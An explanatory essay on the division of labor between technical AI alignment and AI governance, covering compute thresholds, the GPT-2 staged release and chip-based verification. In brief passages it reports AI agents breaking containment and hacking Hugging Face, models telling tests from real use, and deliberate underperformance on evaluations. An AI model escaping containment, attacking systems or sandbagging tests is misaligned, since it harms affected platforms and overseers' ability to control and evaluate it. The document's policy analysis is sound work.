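# How technical AI alignment work and AI governance divide their labor, and where coordination between them fails

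## Two kinds of work and how one is meant to feed the other

Two groups work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. One studies and builds AI systems and tries to make them do what people intend. The other writes, argues for and enforces rules about those systems, and relies on the first group for much of what it knows. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a law whose duties apply only to models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, to train. By the end of 2026, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, knew that this threshold no longer separated the strongest models from the rest. Most of the Claude models released that year fell below it, including some that set records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

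### The kinds of work

Technical alignment work is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Interpretability researchers, for example, look inside a trained network for the computations that produce an answer, partly to check whether the model's explanation of its answer matches how the answer was produced.

Governance work is the research, advocacy and administration concerned with the rules, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. An official who reads a company's notice that it has trained a very large model does governance work, and so does a campaigner for a state bill. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, divides the research into work that clarifies the problem, work that maps who could act on it and how, and work that proposes what they should do. The first category includes the question of how hard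 alignment will be, so governance researchers often start from someone else's technical judgment. According to the review, the literature is better organized on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals.

Technical AI governance is technical research that produces the tools rules depend on, such as tests, audit methods and ways to verify compliance. A research program has developed under that name since 2024. For example, an engineer might design a chip that reports how many computations it has performed. An inspector can use that report to find out whether a developer told the truth about a training run, though the chip does not make the model safer.

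### How many people, and how much money

The most recent detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese estimated the full-time equivalents at each organization he could find from its team page, LinkedIn and its published output, and called the final number for each an intuitive guess. His estimates total 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organizations in technical AI safety, and 500 at 49 organizations in non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. His figures for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

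The non-technical side probably grew less than the fivefold increase these figures suggest over three years. McAleese's own fitted growth rate, about 30% a year, would turn 100 people into 220, and the newer post covers more organizations than the old one. Much of the difference probably comes from people who were already working in 2022 but whom he missed.

The newer totals are probably too low as well. One commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the current ones might be short by 50 to 100%. McAleese granted that he could be missing many company staff who work on safety part of the time. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page and a second-hand source, cites an estimate of "several thousand people" from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, including researchers at major AI companies and in academia. McAleese also lists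 40 technical people and no governance staff at Anthropic, although the company has a federal affairs team.

Six organizations appear on both of his lists, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He counts 50 of the institute's people on the technical list and 25 on the other. The split therefore runs inside organizations as well as between them.

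Money is harder to count. Another wiki page, *Field Building Analysis*, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024. That figure does not separate technical from governance work, and it leaves out what companies and governments pay their own staff. Companies also allocate computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names compute allocation as one of three things the company wanted the public to be able to track. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate covers one week at one company and relies on the company's own definition of safety work, so it would be unwise to project it onto the industry.

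### From a finding to a rule and back

In the simplest account, one group's work is supposed to reach the other in five steps. The compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, went through all five.

Researchers have found that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for models' capabilities.

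The next step is a measurement that others can repeat, and training compute works well for this. It is the product of four numbers: how many chips are used, the operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the chips actually reach, and the length of the run in seconds. Any engineer with the same four inputs will get the same answer. For example, ten thousand chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

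Legislators then write the measure into a rule. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, quoted in *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024), sets the European threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses, and report serious incidents. The imaginary training run above would fall under the European law but not the Californian one. Under either law, the threshold can serve as a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to decide what precautions those models need.

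A public body has to enforce the rule. In Europe the job belongs to the Commission's AI Office, where McAleese counted about 50 people.

Researchers and legislators should then learn from the experience of enforcement. SB 53 depends heavily on this step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put the law into practice, describes it as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. The law responds to what the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may fix a useless rule in place, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime.

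Real cases are less orderly than this. Reuel and colleagues want technical experts involved throughout, informing priorities, turning phrases like "high-risk" into criteria, and checking whether developers comply. Some rules also begin with company practice rather than a published finding. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which are written policies that tie safeguards to the capabilities their models reach. They also report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

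### Where the flow breaks

Coordination fails when the two groups together do worse than they could because knowledge, tools or tasks do not pass between them. This can happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes the people who hold a finding do not pass it on. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a safety argument as much as a commercial one. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations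 were unsure what to make of it, so more readers might have helped. A legislator can now see METR's conclusions but cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

A rule can also require a tool that nobody has built. Reuel and colleagues compared what policy documents from the EU, the United States and China required with what researchers could do in 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI obliged companies to report planned training runs for certain large models, but no method existed to verify whether someone was training such a model, so a developer who didn't report had a good chance of going unnoticed. The EU AI Act calls for evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but a 2023 review that Reuel and colleagues cite found that no evaluations existed for a wide range of risks. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more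 often distinguish a test from real use, which has made some existing tests less dependable. More meetings between researchers and officials would not have supplied these tools, because someone still had to do the research.

A rule can also keep a measure after its technical basis has changed. Compute is a stand-in for capability, and the amount needed to reach a given capability changes. Suppose a certain capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach, and a better algorithm cuts that to a third. The next developer to reach it would use exactly the amount set as California's threshold, and with any further saving the law would no longer cover the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* had advised regulators to keep updating the threshold and to combine it with other measures. Epoch AI projected that more and more models would cross a fixed threshold, which regulators would then need to raise. Since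 June 2026 Anthropic has instead asked for a lower threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

These two views are compatible. A fixed threshold can cover a growing number of middling models while missing some of the best ones. The problem became visible when AI agents from OpenAI broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed the reliance on compute alone.

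Finally, each side may leave a task to the other, such as deciding what counts as adequate risk management. Bengio and colleagues summarize the science and deliberately make no specific policy recommendations. California's legislators left the design of risk management to the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise. Both choices are defensible, but they leave much undecided. Ziosi and colleagues list some of the open questions: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents. Lawyers cannot settle these questions without technical advice from engineers, who have no authority to settle them themselves.

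The same gap appeared with pacing, the idea of deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability reached at the time) advance. Anthropic's chief executive proposed it in an essay. When a draft of the company's federal bill leaked in October 2026, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said in a statement that the draft was incomplete partly because ideas such as pacing were very new. He wrote that his colleagues were still working on "if or how" to turn them into policy language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement.

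### When the message arrives and loses

All of this assumes that the problem is how technical findings are communicated to decision-makers. Decision-makers may instead have understood the findings and rejected them for political or commercial reasons, in which case better communication would have changed little.

The argument over Anthropic's draft bill, which put the frontier line at 10²⁵ FLOP, looks like such a case. The investor David Sacks objected that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks plainly knew what the threshold was and disputed who should bear its burden. But part of his objection was factual, and Epoch AI's projection that more and more models will cross any fixed line partly supports it. McCandlish has said that the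 lower line may burden Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

So a refusal proves little unless we know what the decision-makers knew at the time, and whether they disputed the facts or objected to the burden of acting on them. It also matters at what stage a commercial interest had its effect. Sacks was responding to a proposal that had reached him. In the METR case, a company's confidentiality stopped the evidence before any official could accept or reject it, so this was a failure to pass on a finding, with a partly commercial cause.

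### Two ideas from the study of science and policy

Scholars of environmental policy faced similar problems decades earlier, and two of their concepts are useful here. The political scientist Peter Haas, who studied pollution control in the Mediterranean, developed the idea of an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. He argued that these networks have the most influence when governments are uncertain and seek advice, and that their influence lasts when members join the administration.

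*Trust but Verify* came from people who fit part of that description. By the time it was published, one writer had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and two to Coefficient Giving, a funder; an adviser had gone to OpenAI. Stephen Clare, another of the paper's writers, was also a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, and both documents open with the evidence dilemma. These ties are good evidence of a network, but it is harder to say whether alignment and governance researchers form one epistemic community. Haas's definition requires them to agree on causes and on what counts as evidence, and people can change jobs within a small field without agreeing on either.

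David Guston, a scholar of science policy, describes a boundary organization as one that works between science and politics and is accountable to both. It brings in researchers, officials and professional go-betweens, and helps them produce things that each side can use for its own purposes. A compute threshold is a fair example, since engineers can calculate whether a model exceeds it and lawyers can use it to set which models a rule covers. The process behind the International AI Safety Report comes close to Guston's model. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate its advisory panel, independent experts have full discretion over the text, and the secretariat draws its staff from both the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

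## 2014 to 2021: Governance becomes a separate field

In 2014 only a small circle worked on the risks of advanced AI, and its members generally treated the technology and the strategy around it as one subject. *Superintelligence*, published that year by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covered both. It examined how a very capable system might come to pursue goals nobody intended, and what would happen if one project gained a lead big enough to dominate the world. By 2018 the two subjects had separate research programs. *AI Governance*, by the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018), recommended four chapters of Bostrom's book as an overview of governance questions and cited other parts of it for the technical problem.

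### Two research programs

The technical program took shape in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, who wanted to reduce the risk of accidents. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they defined an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They surveyed 170 papers and sorted the problems by where in the design process things went wrong. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect its reward by driving in circles. An engineer can study that failure, and perhaps fix it, without holding any view about governments.

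This definition leaves out harm that does not begin with a design mistake. Dafoe pointed out that AI could make an inadvertent nuclear war more likely even if nobody misused it and no system malfunctioned, because it might change the military balance faster than states could adapt. He called this a systemic risk and thought the field had relatively neglected it.

Dafoe worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview that predates his agenda, he said that people at the institute had recently formed a group called the Centre for the Governance of AI, with "almost a dozen" members. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe acknowledged the group's funders, including the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving). He also wrote that the field was in its infancy.

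Dafoe's agenda separated technical alignment work, which he called AI safety, from governance. In a footnote he added that the two could serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed. The researchers themselves were less separate, and Dafoe thanked Amodei, Olah and several other technical researchers for their help with the document.

Governance gained more employers of its own, while much of the original network stayed in touch. OpenAI had a policy team, and in 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which advises on technology and national security. Carrick Flynn, who had written with Bostrom and Dafoe at Oxford, was working at CSET by 2020.

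### What Dafoe asked of technical researchers

Dafoe compared governing AI to building a city, where someone has to know the price and strength of steel before anyone can negotiate with residents or draw up a master plan. Governance researchers likewise needed technical facts, and Dafoe asked many questions that only technical people could answer.

He wanted measurements of the inputs to AI progress (computing power, talent, data, insight and money), broken down by company and country, and models that could predict progress from those inputs. He thought experts mostly made occasional, informal predictions and updated informally when they were wrong. He proposed that competing schools of thought instead make many testable predictions that others could score. Even a failed model would be useful, because it would give "hard evidence of our ignorance".

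His most important request was for a "safety production function", an account of how much safety a developer gets from a given amount of money, talent, computing power or testing time, and of when in development the effort is needed. If most of this work can be done early, a developer won't lose much time at the end, but a developer with a close rival will be under pressure to skip work that has to wait until the powerful system exists.

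Researchers now often call the extra cost of building a system safely the alignment tax. Dafoe described a range of views on how high it might be. On the easy view, spending perhaps 1 to 10% of the development cost on safety would reliably prevent catastrophe. On the medium view it would take 10 to 100%, and on the hard view more than 100%. He also listed "We don't know" as a position.

The medium view can lead to very different policies, depending on who has a reason to pay for safety. Companies may already have one, as bridge builders do, or they may gain one after a few early accidents bring lawsuits and regulation, provided people can recover from those accidents. Dafoe also described a bleaker case, in which profit, rivalry and overconfidence keep developers from taking the time they need. Safety might then be quite achievable if developers had two years to work on the finished system,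 but almost impossible otherwise.

Dafoe also asked about verification: whether an outsider could tell if a system is safe, and whether inspectors could check compliance without learning a company's secrets. One idea was to separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities so that non-experts could judge the objectives. He thought technical work of this kind might make international agreements easier to reach.

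### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI soon gave the two groups a practical decision to make together. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists among its authors the technical researchers Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, as well as Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy. Brundage was also the lead author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

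The company withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model about one-twelfth the size. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that no major research group was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

OpenAI had little evidence for the decision. Its staff had seen the model write a page or more of coherent text, and found that about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. They inferred that people might use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. They called the decision an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks, which gave outside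 researchers nothing to study. It urged OpenAI to release the model to academics.

Many machine-learning researchers reacted badly. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the compromise slowed down research "without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, thought the risks were still very far away. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked in a tweet reproduced in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Some researchers approved, such as Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University, who called the decision "amazingly responsible". CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community* reports that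 the response in policy circles was largely positive, even among people who did not think this model was especially risky.

Part of this dispute was factual, because withholding GPT-2 would achieve little if others could easily copy it. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019), a founder of the research group fast.ai, estimated that copying it would cost about $100,000. The earlier GPT model had needed 8 graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed 80 processors. Renting ten servers for a month at about $5,300 each came to roughly $50,000, which he doubled to allow for trial and error. He concluded that a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while many small groups that might build defenses could not. But he also expected replication to take at least a couple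 of months, which would give people time to prepare. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

OpenAI used the time to gather better evidence. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and gave four outside research groups early access. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes one test, in which researchers at Cornell University picked the most readable fake news stories from each model and asked people to rate them. People found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two largest models was about 75%, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. The 355-million-parameter model had been public since May, so withholding the largest one kept back a fairly small improvement.

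The other findings were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of the model on extremist writing and found that the copies could produce text consistent with an ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's output with about 95% accuracy, though a determined adversary could probably evade it. Its staff also monitored public forums and found talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no clear case of it. Solaiman and colleagues added that such monitoring would probably miss states and other well-resourced groups, which were most able to misuse the model.

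Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that by November secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

As a joint decision, this partly succeeded. It brought in evidence that OpenAI had lacked in February and led to discussions about publication with other laboratories, but it did not produce a rule. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some researchers still recommended staged release four years later, but Stability AI lost control of a similar attempt in 2022, when someone leaked the weights of its image generator 12 days after the company first offered access through a hosted service.

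### Wei Dai's observation

The argument over GPT-2 was public, but a more basic disagreement was harder to see because governance researchers did much of their work in unpublished documents. *Advanced AI governance*, the later literature review, estimates that, partly because of this, it captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions.

In 2019 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long written about AI risk, used an online forum to ask where people were discussing global coordination on AI. He had noticed that many technical researchers no longer hoped for a complete solution and were looking for partial ones, which might buy time or would work only with more global cooperation than existed. Someone told him that much strategic discussion was private, partly because people feared that spreading some ideas could do harm. He then gained access to some of the private documents, a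 sample he described as small but probably somewhat representative.

The governance documents Dai read all seemed to assume that, for a reasonable investment in safety, developers could build artificial general intelligence that was both safe and able to compete with less careful rivals. On that assumption, the problem was to prevent a race to the bottom, in which some developers gain a lead by spending too little on safety. The assumption worried Dai because technical researchers increasingly suspected that no feasible investment would be enough. If they were right, governments would at some point have to coordinate to slow, limit or stop the development or use of more capable AI. Dai asked whether his impression was correct and, if so, how to close the gap between the two views.

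The two assumptions lead to different laws. If the alignment tax is small enough for developers to bear, a safety standard that binds them all may solve the problem, since nobody gains by skipping the work. But if nobody knows how to make the system safe, a developer can comply with the standard and still build something dangerous.

Two people replied that Dai's impression seemed right, though one made an exception for Bostrom among the governance people not closely involved in technical work. One suggestion was to first persuade researchers at OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy, and perhaps at DeepMind and a Berkeley research center, then ask them to inform their governance colleagues.

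Dai doubted that this would work. He knew of at least one person who had left a safety organization partly because the task had come to seem too difficult, and another who had admitted privately, but as far as he knew never in public writing, to having little idea how their research would contribute to a safe, competitive system. He thought most safety researchers did not see it as their job to produce evidence that the problem was hard. If he sent a few doubters to talk to governance researchers, the governance researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers. He preferred a private forum where it was normal to raise such doubts frankly. One participant had a very different impression of safety researchers but did not think they could settle the disagreement without discussing particular people.

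Another reply defended the moderate proposals. Its author, who claimed a position about midway between Dai's and the typical governance researcher's, estimated a 10% chance of transformative general AI within 20 years, a 6% chance that people would get such a system and be unable to correct it, and a 5.4% chance that it would also lack sufficient philosophical competence. The author gave extreme international cooperation about a 5% chance. The reply said it would be good if more people worked on that scenario, but that a substantial share of governance researchers should continue with less extreme and more likely solutions, which would build their credibility.

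These numbers imply that if general AI did arrive within 20 years, there was a 60% chance that people could not correct it. On that point the author was close to the worried technical researchers. The author still favored moderation, thinking that such AI was probably further off, that drastic cooperation was unlikely, and that a reputation for sensible advice would be useful later.

Dai's evidence was a small private sample that outsiders cannot check. It also does not fit Dafoe's published agenda, which had included both the view that alignment is hard and "We don't know" a year earlier. Governance researchers had therefore at least seen the question. They lacked a clear answer from technical researchers, partly because some kept their doubts private and partly because none could prove that the problem was too hard.

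### The same gap in 2023

Another forum writer reported much the same mismatch during a 2023 online debate on pausing AI. The writer had talked with about five people in or close to government and concluded that they saw the main task as making sure every large company paid the alignment tax. In the United States, they also wanted to keep China from getting ahead. Technical researchers were not at all confident that any viable amount of time, money or effort would make the default path safe, and they talked about much more drastic measures.

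In 2019 Dai had contrasted technical researchers with governance researchers, but by 2023 the dividing line had moved. The writer now grouped technical researchers with policy researchers at several organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Only the people closest to government still assumed the tax would be manageable. Five conversations are weak evidence, but if the pattern was real, people who studied policy had come to share the doubts before those who made it. The writer saw a hopeful sign in one technically trained person who had recently begun drafting bills. The wider dispute over pausing and advocacy continued for years.

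### Tools for checking and measuring

In April 2019, two months after the GPT-2 announcement, some people from both sides held a workshop on tools developers could use to prove what they said about their systems. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) presented the results a year later. Its 59 authors included staff from OpenAI, Google and CSET, as well as Dafoe and the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. The report argued that ethics principles were not binding and that outsiders usually could not tell whether a company followed them. It said developers should instead make verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument.

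Several of their ten recommendations called for technical work. They wanted developers to attack their own systems to find weaknesses, share what they learned, and pay outsiders who reported bias or safety flaws. They asked standards bodies to work with academics and companies on audit trails, so that an investigator could reconstruct what led to an accident with, say, a self-driving car. They also asked for interpretability research that would help auditors, better tools for protecting private data during training, and security features in AI chips. They wanted at least one laboratory to measure in great detail the computing power a single project used, and to report whether others could adopt the method. Finally, they wanted governments to fund more computing power for university researchers, who could not check companies' results without it.

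One of the questions behind this work was how a developer could know that its competitors would not "cut corners to gain an advantage", the race to the bottom described in the governance documents Dai had read. A halt would also need many of the same tools, since countries that agreed to stop large training runs would need to detect any that continued. People who disagreed about the alignment tax could therefore still agree on what to build. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified and that public agencies would still have to give companies a reason to behave well.

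Their recommendations went mostly to developers, researchers and funders. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) called for governments to do more of the measuring themselves. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark had signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, which had already suggested that governments measure AI's progress and effects. Whittlestone and Clark argued that officials lacked detailed and timely information, and that companies would exploit this to deploy products whose harms fell on other people. They proposed that governments set up programs to track the capabilities and impacts of AI systems, using grants and research partnerships for work they could not do alone. One program would analyze where scientific papers came from to show how competitive a country was in each area of AI. Technical researchers would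 have to supply capability measures that officials could understand and apply repeatedly.

Those measures have been slow to arrive. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* again urged governments to track AI capabilities, this time by requiring developers to report them, with particular attention to systems that could automate AI research. It called work on how AI might cause catastrophic harm "nascent" and warned that benchmarks often miss the capabilities that matter.

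## 2018 to 2023: How compute measurements became legal thresholds

In 2018 Dafoe asked technical researchers to measure the inputs to AI progress. That year Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI did this for training compute in *AI and Compute*. They estimated the compute used to train well-known systems built since 2012 and found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling about every 3.4 months.

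Epoch AI later built a much larger public record of training runs, and longer records gave a slower growth rate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, puts growth in training compute at four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024, compared with more than elevenfold a year in OpenAI's estimate. The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times the European one of 10²⁵, and even at the slower rate, training compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half.

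These records showed how much compute developers used but not what they gained from it. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured this gain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded the pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. When they increased model size and data together, the loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

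Someone who knew the compute of a planned model could predict its loss quite well but its particular abilities much less well, because a lower loss doesn't show what a model can do. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Others reply that for many purposes only the exact right answer counts.

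### Estimating the compute of a training run

Calculating training compute from the chips requires details that developers often keep private. Another method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic for one token. To process the token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The computer then works backward through the network from the model's error, calculating at each layer how to change the parameters and how much of the error to pass to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as processing the token did, so together they add four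 operations per parameter. With N parameters, the total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training run of D tokens.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The European threshold is about 32 times that amount and the American one about 317 times. Four years after GPT-3, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

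The formula is an approximation. It leaves out part of the computation that relates words in a passage to each other, which matters more for long passages. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N has to count just those parameters. The formula also covers a single stage of training, and developers may add others.

### Why compute appealed to governments

People who already believed the finding brought it to the White House. Ben Buchanan, who became President Biden's special adviser on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, that the scaling-laws paper "put real math behind the intuition" that computing power drives progress. GPT-3 then provided more evidence that large investments would pay off, which was enough to convince Buchanan and some others about to join the administration. They first used the idea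 to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, a year before any compute threshold existed.

Buchanan came from CSET, the Georgetown center. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he was brought into the government by Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who was then working in the White House. This is close to Haas's idea of an epistemic community. Buchanan was recalling his own success, but he had published the same view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, so he did not invent it afterward.

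Compute was also a practical basis for a rule because developers choose the model's size (N) and the amount of training data (D) before they start, so they can tell in advance whether a model will exceed a threshold. The EU AI Act's drafters relied on this, reasoning that developers must allocate compute before training begins. Capability tests produce results only after the developer has paid to train the model. Different testers may also use different methods, and a developer could deliberately train a model to perform badly on the tests.

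A very large training run is also hard to hide. It needs thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. The expense keeps most universities and small companies well below a high threshold, so legislators don't need to write an exemption for them. Even supporters of thresholds wanted regulators to use them only as a first filter and to keep them up to date.

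### What governance researchers added

Enforcing a reporting threshold requires a way to catch developers who don't report. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed one in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (the title refers to a DeepMind language model). AI chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of each training run, including its data and settings. An inspector could later check whether records from some of the chips matched a run the developer had declared. Governments would also need to track who bought the chips, so that developers could not build up a secret supply.

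The inspector could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Shavit also meant the scheme to protect companies' secrets. However, it depended on changes to the chips and on methods for checking transcripts that researchers had not finished when Biden issued his order a few months later.

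*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and 23 colleagues, argued that very capable models are hard to regulate for three reasons: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once people have access to a model, and models can spread quickly. It proposed safety standards for such models, registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building, and powers to enforce compliance, possibly through licenses. An appendix on legal definitions gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example of a possible threshold.

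People from both groups wrote the paper together. They included Shavit, Miles Brundage of OpenAI, and Jess Whittlestone, who had earlier called for governments to monitor AI. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, who published a critique of compute thresholds a year later, was also a co-author.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its main elements had already appeared in testimony from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the American government. Jason Matheny had left the White House to run RAND.

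Matheny (2023) recommended in *Artificial Intelligence*, his April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, that the government use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters and training runs. He suggested a threshold of 10²⁷ "bit operations" for training runs. If one 16-bit calculation counts as 16 bit operations, as it does under American chip export rules, this threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

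On September 19, six weeks before the order, his colleague Jeff Alstott gave another Senate subcommittee the figure of 10²⁶ operations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". OpenAI's GPT-4 is usually estimated at about a fifth of the threshold, which fits that description. Alstott therefore justified the figure by comparison with existing models. He did not claim that anything in particular became dangerous at 10²⁶, and such a claim could not have been derived from the scaling laws.

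RAND also helped with the order itself, though people dispute how much. The ranking Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to Matheny that Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts from RAND staff, especially for the order's section on safety and security. The letter is openly hostile, but it includes a RAND spokesperson's reply that the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator was also worried about RAND's funding, which VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* also describes. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

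The letter overstates the match when it claims that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier project, with the power to hold back unsafe models, and the order's reporting rules contain neither. He also proposed that clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips be reported to the government, but the order set its threshold at a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, using the chip speed in Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). Officials evidently changed some of RAND's suggestions or took figures from elsewhere.

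The order does not explain why it uses 10²⁶. Most likely, it was a round number already circulating among governance researchers, chosen because it was just above the training compute of the models of the day. RAND probably brought it into the drafting, though none of the documents proves this.

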